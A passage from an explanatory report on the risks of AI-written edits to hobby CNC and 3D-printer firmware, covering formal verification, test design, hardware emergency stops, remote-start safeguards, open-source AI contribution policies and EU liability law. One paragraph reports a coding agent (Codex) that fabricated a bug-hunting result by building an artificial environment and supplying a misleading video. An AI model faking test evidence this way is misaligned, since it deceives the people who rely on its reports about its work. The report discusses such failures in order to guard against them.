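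Someone has to write the properties, and AI-written programs seldom come with any. BMC-Agent uses Claude to propose them. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a function reads four bytes from memory without checking that four are there. Claude first proposes that the function is safe given any valid address, but the checker finds a case with fewer than four bytes. Claude then proposes a stricter condition, and the checker tests whether the functions that call this one always meet it.

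The stricter condition needs its own check because it could hide a real fault. If the model only added a condition ruling out short inputs, the counterexample would disappear but the program would be no safer. The system therefore rejects a condition if it finds that an existing caller can break it.

BMC-Agent checked 600 VibeOS functions at an estimated cost of about $0.15 each. It also led to 14 corrections that Linux maintainers accepted, so it can find faults in mature code written by people. Its results apply only within the chosen limits and are little evidence of how a motor will behave.

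A stronger method is to prove that a function meets a written contract for all permitted inputs. Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2026) tried this on two control modules for Scania trucks in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code*. They trusted the contracts but not the code, whether a person or a model had written it. They examined each module with a compiler, the proof tool Frama-C WP, a MISRA checker, and a new tool that checks how the module interacts with the rest of the program.

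The new tool could help check edits because a function can return the right answer and still do something it shouldn't. The engineer lists which outside functions a module may call and in what order, and the tool reports any other call. On a router, this could ensure that new display code never calls the spindle or settings functions.

One module blocks a gearbox when a shift could make the engine run too fast. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a version that passed all four checks, and GPT-4o wrote one that passed all but the MISRA check. The other module warns the driver when the steering fluid is low. In the reported runs, the tool could not prove any AI-written version of this module correct within ten minutes, although it proved the Scania engineers' version in about eight seconds. The AI-written versions could still be correct.

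The engineers' gearbox code also failed the MISRA check, with six violations of required rules. Amilon and colleagues attribute the violations to Scania using its own version of the rules, so a violation is not always a fault.

A verification engineer needed about two weeks per module, mostly to write the contracts. The steering fluid module's 88 lines of C needed 271 lines of specifications. The written requirements were so poor that the researchers sometimes had to read the existing code to understand them. A proof is also harder for Grbl because its step interrupt can break into the main program at almost any point, whereas Scania's modules run one step after another. A non-expert can run a finished proof but can't realistically write one or judge whether it proves the right thing.

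### When a test repeats the mistake

A model can write faulty code and a test that the code passes. Suppose a pressed limit switch makes its pin go low on the owner's machine, but the model writes code that stops the motors when the pin goes high. If the model's test also sets the pin high to simulate a press, the motors stop and the test passes. Repeating the test would not reveal the fault, because the code and the test share the same error.

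Formal methods have the same weakness. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, describes a system in which a single language model writes the C code, a mathematical model of that code and a mapping between the two. If the language model misreads the request, all three can agree and still be wrong. In another study it covers, the researchers corrected the mathematical models by hand before checking them. Sun and colleagues warn that a contract drawn only from a function's code can record an error as intended behaviour, so their system also examines how the rest of the program uses the function.

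A coding agent can fake a test result. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu describes asking Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named a plausible change and supplied a video of the feature working before it and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial environment to produce the failure.

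Luu still prefers heavy testing to human review, and says the best software quality he has seen came from a process with many tests and no review. His account is encouraging for people who cannot review code, but he spent a decade at a company with an unusually strong testing process, so he knows what to test and when to distrust a result.

Independent requirements reduce the problem because the right answer no longer comes from the model that wrote the code. The owner writes them before the edit, in terms of what the machine must do. For the false limit alarms, they could be:

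- When a switch is pressed at top speed, the step pulses stop within 1 millisecond.
- The same happens for every switch, in both directions of travel.
- The spindle output goes off and stays off.
- After the switch is released, nothing moves until someone resets the controller.
- Short electrical pulses on the switch wire do not stop the job.

The first and last requirements may conflict, because a very short real press and a noise pulse can produce the same signal at the chip. If they do conflict, the noise needs a fix in the wiring. It is better to find this in the written requirements than to let the model resolve it without the user's knowledge.

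A fresh session, preferably with a different model, can turn the list into tests without seeing the new code. The owner should supply the wiring facts, since two models may make the same guess about how a switch is wired. The tests should then run on a deliberately broken copy of the firmware, for example one with hard limits turned off. If they all still pass, none of them tests the hard-limit alarm. Requirements that the owner forgets will remain untested, however many models are used.

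### The cheapest check for each fault

The table assumes that an agent can build the firmware and run the tools, and that the owner can supply facts about the machine.

| Fault | Cheapest check likely to expose it | What the non-expert can do | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection turned off in the settings | Comparison of the settings before and after | All of it | Code that has the same effect without changing a setting |
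| Configuration file for another version | Comparison of the version label and settings with the project's instructions | Most of it | A mismatch the instructions do not mention |
| Reversed signal | Emulator or bare-board test that changes each input | Supply the wiring table and press the switches | An input that nobody changes |
| Wrong units | Unit test with an expected distance or time | Supply the expected value | A conversion elsewhere in the program |
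| Number too large for its memory | `-Wconversion`, then a test at the longest travel | Supply the longest travel | A conversion that silences the warning |
| Array too short, or no starting value | Compiler warnings and static analysis | Ask for new reports only | Sizes fixed only while the program runs |
| Slow code in an interrupt | Pulse timing on the real chip at top speed | Supply the top speed; may need help with the instrument | A delay that needs a rare combination of events |
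| Data split by an interrupt | Engineer's review of every shared variable | Find a reviewer | A shared variable that the reviewer overlooks |
| Alarm or recovery path that no longer works | Emulator test that triggers each alarm in each state, including homing | List the alarms and states | A fault that depends on exact timing |
| Protective check removed as a "bug" | Diff, followed by a question to the project's maintainers | Most of it | A check whose purpose nobody remembers |

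## What makes a machine safe to run after its firmware has changed?

A fault that appears once in several months can get past every software check, so an owner also needs protection that works when the firmware is wrong. Most of that protection is in the machine's wiring. The owner can test this protection and much of the firmware's behaviour without reading any code.

### An emergency stop that bypasses the firmware

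An emergency-stop button can send a signal to the microcontroller, or it can cut the power to the motors and spindle. If it only sends a signal, the firmware has to read the input and act on it. A frozen program never reads the input, and an edit can make the firmware reverse, delay or ignore it. Grbl_ESP32's *E Stop Button* says the project deliberately omits direct support for these buttons because an emergency stop should cut the main power. *Emergency Stop Sense Input*, from the industrial motion controller maker Aerotech, warns that this input has no safety rating and should only monitor a separate safety circuit.

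An emergency stop button can also cut power to the controller but leave the spindle running. In *E-stop did not stop VFD, spindle or IoT Power Strip*, Brian describes pressing the red button on his Onefinity router's controller. The axes stopped, but the spindle kept turning at 18,000 revolutions per minute because the button cut only the controller's power. With the Z motor no longer holding it up, the spindle slid down and drove the cutter through the board underneath. In *Buildbotics Emergency Stop issue*, Mike R found the same problem when he tested his button at 12,000 revolutions per minute. His controller and screen shut down at once, but the spindle kept running.

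Releasing the emergency stop button can also be dangerous. Smoothieware's *Emergency Stop Setup*, a guide for a hobby controller board, warns that if the button cuts only the motor supply, the board keeps sending step pulses and the machine moves again as soon as the button is released. A contributor to *Emergency stop button/tensions* points out that the same problem can occur even when the button cuts the mains, because a controller that draws power from a laptop's USB cable keeps running. By the time the motors have power again, the controller has counted steps that they never made, so the job continues in the wrong place.

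The usual remedy is a self-latching relay, an electrically operated switch that holds itself closed. The current for its coil passes through every stop button and through one of the relay's own contacts. Pressing any button interrupts the current, the relay opens, and larger switches called contactors disconnect the motors and spindle. Releasing the button does not close the relay, because the relay's own contact is now open. Someone has to press a separate ON button to close it again. In Smoothieware's example, a 1.2-metre mill has four stop buttons so that one is always within reach, and the relay also signals the controller to stop the job.

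| What the button acts on | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An input on the microcontroller | Whatever the firmware switches off | Nothing stops if the program has frozen or misreads the input |
| The controller's own supply | The step pulses | A spindle with a separate supply keeps turning |
| Motor and spindle power | Everything that drives the machine | The spindle coasts, Z may drop, and motion may resume on release |
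| Motor and spindle power through a latching relay, plus a signal to the controller | The same, and the job | The spindle coasts and Z may drop |

Some emergency stops work partly through hardware and partly through firmware. According to *AltMill E-stop info*, the button on one hobby router cuts the power to the stepper motors and signals the microcontroller to switch off the accessories. A bad firmware edit could leave the accessories running even though the button still cuts power to the motors. In *Emergency Stop Relay*, an owner had an emergency-stop input that left his router's relay switched on, and one reply said that a software-controlled stop should be labelled a "stop-suggestion" button.

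Most owners should not build the power-cutting part alone. According to Smoothieware, mains voltage and even direct current above 50 volts are deadly, and readers without the necessary skills should find someone who has them.

### Switches, guards and other independent protections

A normally closed switch is fail-safe because it opens the circuit when pressed, and a broken wire has the same effect. *E-Stop Wiring*, by the CNC controller maker MASSO, recommends this type for emergency stops. According to grblHAL's *First Run Grbl Settings*, the firmware is set up for this type by default, so a new controller with nothing connected to its emergency-stop input starts in the alarm state. A language model could clear that alarm by inverting the input. The controller would then start normally, but a broken wire in the emergency-stop circuit would no longer trigger the alarm.

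A normally closed switch does not reveal every wiring fault. If a clamp crushes its two wires together, current bypasses the switch and the circuit looks healthy even when the button is pressed. Industrial stop buttons therefore often use two separate circuits, which a safety relay compares. The contacts can also stick. Eaton's *Emergency stop and emergency switching off, Not-Aus vs. Not-Halt* says that emergency-stop devices must have positive-opening contacts, which the button forces apart mechanically.

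A guard works without electricity, but a door in it needs an interlock. In Grbl_ESP32's *Control Switches*, the door input is an interlock that normally acts like a feed hold. Because this interlock is software, a firmware edit can disable it. A hardwired interlock places the door switch in the emergency-stop circuit. The cutter may still be turning when the door opens, so some factory machines also lock the door until the cutter has stopped.

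A thermal fuse protects a heater by permanently breaking its circuit at a set temperature. It suits a printer's heated bed better than its nozzle, because many thermal fuses cannot withstand a nozzle's normal working temperature.

An external watchdog works like the chip's own watchdog timer, but it is a separate circuit and cuts the power when the controller's regular pulses stop. An edit can still defeat it by moving the code that sends the pulses into a timer interrupt, because the pulses may then continue after the main program has frozen.

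### When cutting the power is not enough

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Eaton summarises them as follows:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically.
- Category 1 slows the machine under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 slows it under control and leaves the power on.

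Eaton says that a category 2 stop must not be used in dangerous situations. Grbl's feed hold resembles a category 2 stop for a router's axes, and it also leaves the spindle turning, so a pause button cannot replace an emergency stop.

Many industrial motor drives have a safe torque off input, which disables the part of the drive that powers the motor. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* assigns this function to stop category 0. Schneider Electric adds that the motor coasts without braking and that mains voltage remains inside the drive. Safe torque off therefore prevents the drive from starting the motor but does not make the wiring safe to touch.

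Coasting matters most for the spindle. A contributor to *Spindle/Z Slider dropping / Spindle drop down on Poweroff/Estop (Elite Series)* writes that a high-speed spindle may take minutes to stop after a power cut. A spindle that slows evenly to a stop from 24,000 revolutions per minute over one minute makes another 12,000 turns. A category 1 stop can use the drive to brake the spindle before the power is cut. A timer outside the controller should cut the power after a few seconds, whether or not the braking has worked.

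A vertical axis has the opposite problem, because it needs power to stay where it is. The weight tries to turn the screw backwards with this torque:

torque = weight × advance per turn ÷ 2π

An 8 kg spindle assembly weighs about 78 newtons. If the screw advances 5 mm per turn, that weight puts a torque of 78 × 0.005 ÷ 6.28, or about 0.06 newton-metres, on the screw. A 10 mm advance doubles the torque. Friction and the motor's magnets may resist the smaller torque but not the larger one. This is consistent with the explanation Brian received, since his Z slider had a steeper screw than an earlier model that usually stayed up.

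One remedy is a motor with a brake that clamps the shaft when the brake loses power. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, warns that wear or oil can weaken such a brake. DGUV prefers a category 1 stop, in which the motor halts the axis before its power is cut, so that the brake only has to hold the axis still. Where people reach under the axis, DGUV recommends an automatic brake test at least every eight hours or once a shift. For maintenance, it recommends supporting the axis or lowering it as far as possible, then locking the mains switch off. A router owner can put a wooden block under the spindle assembly and unplug the machine before changing a cutter.

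### What a safety rating measures

ISO 13849-1 covers the parts of a machine's control system that perform safety functions, such as stopping the spindle when a door opens. It grades each function from a to e by how often the function is likely to fail dangerously. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* gives the limits:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At most, in 1,000 hours of use |
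|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 10% |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 1% |
| c | 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 | About 0.3% |
| d | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | About 0.1% |
| e | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | About 0.01% |

An owner cannot establish level d by using the machine, because the rule of three would require about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Manufacturers calculate the level from component data and the design, including whether the function has a second channel and checks itself. The rating applies to the whole chain from sensor to power switch, so a rated button connected to a cheap relay module does not make a rated emergency stop.

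The standard's way of describing a safety function is more useful to a hobbyist than its grades. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), designers must specify, among other things, what triggers the function, what the machine must do, how quickly, what happens if the power fails, and when it may restart. For a router, an owner could write: "When anyone presses the red button, the motors and spindle lose power within a tenth of a second. The Z axis stays up. Nothing moves until someone presses ON." The owner doesn't need to know any code to write this or to test most of it.

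DGUV also reports a new requirement that designers minimise users' motivation to defeat a safety function. A stop that requires ten minutes of setup afterwards gives people a reason to hesitate. A Maslow owner in *Is the Stop Button supposed to do something?* relies on a power switch because the machine finishes the moves already in its buffer before the on-screen stop button takes effect, but cutting the power means repeating the belt routine. The maintainer's side describes the pause button as almost instant, so owners can use it for small problems and keep the power switch for emergencies.

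In *Jackpot*, Bill asked how to connect an emergency stop to his router's controller. One reply described a switch that cuts the 24-volt supply to a machine's motors and heaters and engages its Z brakes, but leaves the computer on. The builder had used a similar switch several times while tracing a loose motor wire, but recommended a separate master switch as well.

### A test sequence for an edited router

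The steps below run from the least dangerous to the most. The owner should do steps 4 to 9 on the old firmware first, because it is easier to compare the new firmware's results with ones they have already seen than with numbers in a manual. The cutter stays out until step 11, and the collet and nut that hold it should be off whenever the spindle runs without it. If a step fails, the owner switches off the machine and goes no further until someone has found the cause.

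| Step | What to do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the old version | Copy the firmware, configuration file, settings and offsets to another device | All the files open or have the expected size |
| 2. Confirm that it can be restored | Write the saved copy back before installing the edit | The old version label and settings return, and the machine homes as before |
| 3. Power the logic alone | Disconnect motor and spindle power, then flash the edit over USB | The new label appears, only expected settings differ, and the spindle output stays off |
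| 4. Trip every switch by hand | Press and release each switch, then unplug it | The right input changes, and an unplugged normally closed switch reads as pressed |
| 5. Press the emergency stop | Do this during a slow move with the spindle on | Motors and spindle lose power, Z stays up, and releasing the button starts nothing |
| 6. Move each axis slowly | Move 10 mm, then 100 mm, then across the full travel | Direction, distance and speed are right |
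| 7. Trip a limit while moving | Test every switch slowly, then at top speed | The axis stops as promptly as before, the alarm appears, and the spindle goes off |
| 8. Lose the USB or network link | Disconnect it during a long move | Motion ends as the manual describes, the stop still works, and reconnecting starts nothing |
| 9. Reset during motion | Press reset during a slow move | Motion and spindle stop, and nothing moves until the owner clears the alarm |
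| 10. Make a dry run | Run the whole job above the work at full speed, with the spindle off | The path clears every clamp, and the tool returns to its starting mark |
| 11. Make a shallow cut | Cut 1 to 2 mm deep in scrap | The dimensions and both diagonals are right |

For step 1 on an ESP32, Espressif's *Basic Commands* gives `read-flash 0 ALL`, which copies the chip's entire flash memory to a file. The file may contain the owner's Wi-Fi password, so it should stay private. An Arduino Uno keeps Grbl's settings in a separate memory, so a copy of the program does not include them. Sienci Labs, which makes hobby routers, lists `$$` as the command to display the settings and `$#` as the command to display the stored offsets.

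The owner should check that the saved file restores a working machine. In step 2, Espressif's tool automatically checks that the chip holds what the tool wrote, and Espressif's *Advanced Commands* describes a further byte-by-byte comparison. Neither check shows that the machine works afterwards, so the owner should also home it. The old firmware needs the old configuration, as Wes found when he downgraded his Maslow.

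Step 3 keeps the power off because pins can switch on unexpectedly before the firmware starts. In *STM32L412 some GPIOs default to Output mode with blank flash* (2022), a designer fitted a resistor to hold a power converter off until the program took control. The chip was blank, so its built-in loader ran and switched the pin on, which destroyed the converter. A multimeter on the spindle output during flashing, startup and reset can reveal a lasting fault of this kind, though it may miss a very short pulse.

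For step 4, the command `?` shows the active inputs in Grbl. A reply in *Z-axis stops not working* gives `$Limits` for FluidNC and `M119` for Marlin. A contributor to *Jackpot 3 no Endstop LED's?* thinks the switches on the Jackpot 3 board work on USB power alone, which would let the owner check them with the motors off.

*Testing the Emergency Stop Switch*, part of a CNC machine's manual, covers step 5. It tells users to be ready to pull the power plug in case the button fails, and not to use the machine if it does. Smoothieware recommends repeating emergency-stop tests weekly or monthly, depending on use.

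Step 7 is necessary even if every switch passed step 4. For example, gojimmypi, a CNC owner, had connected limit switches that did nothing until he changed `$21` from 0 to 1. A machine's owner can measure the stopping distance at top speed by fitting a light bracket that presses the switch 100 mm early, which leaves room for a late stop. The owner also needs to watch the spindle, because a sample FluidNC configuration in *Auto Router on/off* contains the line `off_on_alarm: false`, which leaves the spindle relay on after an alarm.

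Marlin may fail step 7 even if the edit introduced no fault, because by default it ignores limit switches except during homing, according to a contributor to *EndStop switch*. Running the test on the old firmware should reveal this to the owner.

In step 8, a controller powered through the USB cable should stop at once, but one with its own supply may keep going. If it has 18 moves of 50 mm queued and travels at 100 mm/s, it will cover another 900 mm in 9 seconds. A job stored on the controller may run to the end. Stopping and continuing can both be normal, but the owner has to know which to expect before relying on a laptop's stop button.

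The dry run in step 10 has to be at full speed, because several faults do not appear at low speed. *Safety*, a checklist for hobby milling machines, advises making first cuts at reduced speed with a hand near the stop, which suits step 11.

### Which of the earlier faults would fail the tests

A stepper motor that slips usually ends up a multiple of four full steps from its correct position. If the imaginary router's motor has 200 steps per turn and 8 microsteps per step, and its belt advances 20 mm per turn, four full steps are 32 microsteps, or 0.4 mm. Lowering a pointed tool to a fine pencil cross before and after the dry run would show an error of that size.

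| Fault | Step likely to expose it | How it could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits turned off | 3 or 7 | The owner tests only homing and normal cuts |
| Reversed switch signal | 4 | Nobody operates that input |
| 500 mm move that goes to −319.2 mm | 6 | Every test move ends below about 409 mm |
| Speed multiplied by 60 | 6 | The error is in a command that the test does not use |
| 50-millisecond filter and feed hold | 7, at top speed | The owner trips the switch only at 10 mm/s |
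| Message inside the step routine | 10 | The motor does not slip, or two slips cancel out |
| Lost corrections for squaring the gantry | 11 | The test piece is too small to show the error |
| Position read in two parts | Probably none | The interrupt has to arrive at an exact instant |
| Alarm flag erased by the main program | Probably none | The same |

The 500 mm test should start about 100 mm from the end of the axis, so that at 10 mm/s the owner has about 10 seconds to notice if the carriage is going the wrong way. A 400 by 300 mm rectangle works well for checking the squaring error. If the gantry leans by 1 mm over the shorter side, the diagonals differ by 1.6 mm, which is enough to detect with a tape measure.

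Repeating step 7 would be unlikely to reveal the fault that erases the alarm flag. Suppose the main program changes the flags 1,000 times a second and is vulnerable for 0.3 microseconds each time. Pressing the switch at a random moment would then have a 0.03% chance of triggering the fault, and ten presses would have about a 0.3% chance. The emergency stop protects against this fault because it doesn't use the flag.

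New features need their own tests. To test the dust extractor pause, the owner should switch the extractor off and on again during the dry run. The carriage should stop and stay stopped until the owner presses resume. If the emergency stop relies on a firmware input, the owner should also press it during homing, when Grbl doesn't raise its usual alarms for the limit inputs.

### When a coding agent can flash firmware or start a job

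On its own, an agent can safely save backups, build firmware, run emulators and test a bare board. It can also flash the machine's controller if the motors, spindle and any heater or laser have no power. A person should be at the machine to restore that power, make the first movement after flashing, clear an alarm, turn off a protection to diagnose a fault, or start a job.

Factory equipment already has rules for remote starts. DGUV's 2023 summary says designers must limit remote access so that nobody can be in the danger zone unnoticed when the machine does something dangerous. Atlas Copco's *Emergency Stop*, which covers a controller for powered assembly tools, requires an emergency-stop function whenever someone uses remote start. Its *EM Stop Connection Scenarios* includes a separate switch that enables remote start, and the switch stays off on a controller without an emergency stop.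 An agent that starts a CNC router over Wi-Fi creates the same danger, although these rules were not written for language models.

A confirmation typed from another room is a weak safeguard. The person typing it sees the controller's status, which may read "Ready To Cut" even when a belt is 15 mm out of position, but cannot see a loose clamp or a child who has walked up to the machine. A camera helps but has blind spots. Conditions can also change between the confirmation and the first movement, particularly if the agent uploads a file or homes the machine in between. People who confirm the same routine every day may stop looking. The confirmation also exists only in software, so an agent with direct access to the controller may be able to send the start command without it.

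The latching relay is a stronger check. The owner presses the stop button before the agent flashes anything, which cuts power to the motors and spindle but leaves the controller on. Only the ON button can restore that power, so the agent cannot do it with a text command. The button should be out of the cutter's reach, in a spot with a view of the whole machine. The owner can also let the controller open the relay at the end of each job, so that the next job needs another press. DGUV notes that a manual reset must respond to a change in the signal, so taping the button down should not work.

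### Changes for heaters and lasers

For a 3D printer, the owner can repeat TH3D Studio's test with the heater disconnected. The firmware should report a fault within the time its settings allow. It should also report a fault if the owner unplugs the sensor while the heater is cold. A reset during heating should turn the heater output off.

A contributor to *Emergency Stop killing power without killing Pi/Reprap Firmware* notes that cutting all the power to a 3D printer also stops the nozzle's cooling fan, so leftover heat can spread upwards into parts that should stay cool. For a control fault, it is better to cut the heater's supply and leave the fan on. In a fire, the owner should cut all the power, using a switch that is not next to the printer.

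The first tests on a laser cutter should measure the control signal with the laser's power supply disconnected. The signal should be off after startup, a pause, a reset, an alarm, a lost connection and the end of a job. MASSO advises using the emergency-stop relay to disable the laser directly, and a switch on the cover can interrupt the same circuit.

An owner in *GRBL Laser* removed the build option `DISABLE_LASER_DURING_HOLD` because paused jobs did not resume properly. He then paused the machine in the middle of long moves and near several short ones, and the laser turned off every time. This was a sensible test of the protection his edit might have broken, but he still wasn't comfortable sleeping while the machine ran.

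## Who is responsible for a change its user cannot read?

An owner who installs an AI-written change on a private machine is mostly responsible for it. Sellers and employers have wider duties, which are the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. Many firmware projects have rules for AI-written contributions, but those rules protect the shared program and do not apply to a build that someone flashes at home.

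### What firmware projects require

A fault in shared firmware spreads quickly. According to Klipper's contribution guide, thousands of printers often run a change within a few weeks of it being accepted. Klipper's reviewers look for errors but generally do not test the code, so submitters must test it before submitting it. Anyone who fixes a defect should understand its cause in general terms.

As of July 2026, that guide had no rule on AI. Klipper's maintainer, Kevin O'Connor, confirmed in the forum thread *Guidelines for code obtained with help of AI tools* that there was no official policy. He saw no problem with using AI to analyse or audit code. For AI-written code, he would almost certainly follow other popular projects, but he found little consensus among them. As of August 2026, the guide for LinuxCNC, which runs CNC machines from a PC, had no AI rule either.

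Projects whose software controls aircraft have gone further. ArduPilot's developers wrote their guidelines for the AI tools as well as for the people using them. A model that is unsure about failsafe logic must stop and flag it for human review instead of guessing. A model asked to hide its part in the work should add a cake emoji to the summary to alert the reviewer. PX4's *AI Coding Assistants*, the policy of another drone autopilot, relies on contributors to disclose AI use in good faith because reviewers cannot reliably detect it. If reviewers discover undisclosed use later, they can remove the change. Both projects forbid invented test results.

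The *AI Policy* of RIOT, an operating system for small devices, bans agents, such as GitHub's Copilot agent, that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. RIOT's developers want to avoid contributions that take more time to review than they are worth. The Maslow project, by contrast, lets Copilot draft its fixes.

Maintainers of ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, close without review any proposal that uses functions a model has invented, under the ROS committee's *Guidelines for AI-Assisted Contributions in the ROS Project*. A maintainer of a navigation package replied that nonsensical AI-written security reports and rewrites had brought him close to burnout.

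| Project | When contributors must disclose AI use | What they must understand |
|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot | Always, including how much the AI did | Every line |
| PX4 | In every saved change, with the tool and model | Every line |
| ROS PMC | When AI created a material part | Every line |
| RIOT | When AI created a substantial amount | Enough to answer reviewers' questions themselves |
| Klipper | No rule | The general cause of any defect they fix |
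| LinuxCNC | No rule | Enough to explain the change and its purpose |

Some projects accept even less AI-generated code. *Rules regarding AI-generated patches* (2026), from the free design program FreeCAD, rejects raw AI output and advises against using AI at all, though it allows AI as an aid. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* allows only humans to give the legal sign-off on a change. One kernel maintainer, gregkh (2026), refuses AI-assisted patches to the drivers in his staging area unless they fix a security bug and the submitter proves the fix on the hardware that the driver controls.

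A non-expert cannot meet a requirement to understand every line of code. In the *Guidelines for code obtained with help of AI tools* thread, one member objected that language models let people with ideas get results without learning to code, and that nobody expects every driver to be a mechanic. Another replied that the driver is like someone who uses the software, while the developer is like the mechanic. The reply is fair for code that thousands of other machines will run, because a maintainer needs someone who can explain a fault when it appears.

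Non-experts can still contribute evidence. Klipper's developers welcome reports, including reports of failure, from people who have tested a proposed change on a named printer. The member who made the driver comparison had used a model to write a patch for a different project, and had disclosed this. He posted the patch for people who could test it but not program. He said it had worked, although the project had not yet approved it.

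### Builds that never reach the project

Klipper's guide has a rule of thumb that a change should serve at least 100 real users. It also tells submitters to experiment in their own copies of the code. The project is therefore unlikely to review a feature for one unusual machine, even if the feature is well written.

The owner of a machine doesn't need the project's approval to run a change on it. No maintainer had to agree when Wes had Claude Code downgrade his Maslow. As one member said in the Klipper thread, the dispute was about what other people should do with a model's output, not about anyone's freedom to use a model to change Klipper. The ROS rules likewise apply only to the organisation's own repositories.

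Klipper and Grbl both use version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone run and modify the program and disclaims any warranty as far as the law allows. An owner who flashes a private build has no reviewer and usually no claim against the volunteers who wrote the original.

### Locked firmware and the owner's freedom to change it

A manufacturer can block private builds by signing its firmware. It attaches a digital signature to each official file, and a small startup program on the chip runs only files with a valid signature. An agent could still edit the source code, but the machine would not run the edited firmware.

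Such a lock would stop an operator who is tired of a door sensor from installing firmware that ignores it. It would also stop useful repairs, such as TH3D Studio's replacement firmware for the Anycubic printer with the unprotected bed heater. If a manufacturer goes out of business, there may be nobody left to sign a correction.

The GPL also limits what a seller can lock. A company that sells a consumer machine containing Grbl or Klipper must give buyers the source code. It must normally also give them whatever they need to install a modified version, including any keys, unless nobody, including the company, can replace the installed program. The company can still refuse to support a machine that its buyer has modified.

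A small, separate safety module avoids much of this conflict. It would monitor the door and emergency stop and control power to the motors and spindle, while the owner could still change the motion firmware. If the module has its own firmware, the maker can lock it, but then only the maker can fix its faults. The latching relay from the previous section does part of this job and has no firmware for an agent to edit.

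### When an edit makes someone a manufacturer in the EU

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes ordinary office machines but explicitly covers 3D printers. Its definition of machinery, which includes powered assemblies with moving parts, also fits a CNC router.

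An edit to a machine already on the market or in use is a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The added danger calls for new protection. This means either guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

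The modification can be physical or digital, so a firmware edit can qualify. No court has yet applied this definition, but its wording suggests these results:

| Edit to a router | Added danger | Protection it would call for | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer alarm message | None | None | No |
| Acceleration too high for the frame | The frame may loosen or tip | Bracing | Probably |
| Job resumes when the dust extractor restarts | Unexpected movement near a hand | Perhaps a guard linked to the stop circuit | Possibly |
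| Hard limits turned off | The carriage can hit the frame | The old protection, switched back on | Unclear |

The last row shows a weakness in the definition. Turning off a protection can be more dangerous than adding a feature, but the obvious remedy is to restore the old protection rather than add a new one. The manufacturer may also have foreseen the change, because Grbl offers it as an ordinary setting.

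According to the recitals (explanatory notes) in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine should carry out a new conformity assessment to show that it meets the EU's safety requirements before putting it into service or on the market. Repairs and maintenance that leave the machine compliant do not count as substantial modifications.

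Under Article 18, a non-professional who substantially modifies their own machine for their own use does not take on a manufacturer's duties. This exception covers only modification, and the European Union's definition of a manufacturer includes a person who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use. Read literally, these rules give a hobbyist who builds a router from parts more duties than one who buys a router and rewrites its firmware.

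Software can also be a regulated product by itself if someone supplies it separately to perform a safety function. A program that only monitors a door switch could qualify. Ordinary motion firmware fits less well, since the definition mainly covers components that the machine can run without. Supplying a product for free still counts if it is part of a commercial activity.

The starting date has not changed despite several amendments. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 27 July 2026, still gives 20 January 2027, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirmed it in August. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* states that there is no transitional period. Dealers can still supply machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before that date.

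Manufacturers will also have to protect safety-critical software against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must record evidence of changes to it. The record covers legitimate changes too, so the requirement does not ban owners from modifying the software. After an accident, an investigator could use the record to find out which firmware was running.

In January 2026, CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) set out a joint industry appeal for more time. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives want the provisions postponed to 11 December 2027, to start together with the Cyber Resilience Act. The amendments up to July 2026 did not make this change.

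### Who pays for a defect in the EU

The Machinery Regulation governs how people make and modify machines. Compensation for injuries falls partly under the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive makes a manufacturer liable if a defect in its product injures someone or damages private property. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

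The Directive treats software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, so the volunteers behind a project like Grbl would normally not be liable. A company that sells a CNC router with the same program built in is liable for defects anywhere in the machine, including in the free code.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially also counts as its manufacturer. The Machinery Regulation determines which modifications to machines are substantial. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part the modification did not affect. This could be difficult with firmware, because one chip runs everything and a slow display routine can stop the motors.

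A manufacturer keeps control over modifications that it authorises or consents to, so custom builds of that kind are not "outside the original manufacturer's control". If a company's own bot compiles a build for a customer, the company could remain liable for it in the EU. Ian Abbott assumed that such builds for the Maslow were at the user's own risk, but under the Directive a manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

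The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, will require manufacturers of connected products to handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then markets it counts as a manufacturer. Once the Act applies, a company could break it by selling routers with a security hole like the missing certificate check in Lang's update feature, but an owner who ran the feature at home would not.

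### Employers and altered machines in the United States

US workplace rules concern the state of the machine, regardless of who wrote its code. The federal machine-guarding standard, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires employers to protect operators and other employees nearby from hazards such as rotating parts and flying chips. The rules protect employees, so they do not cover a hobbyist working alone.

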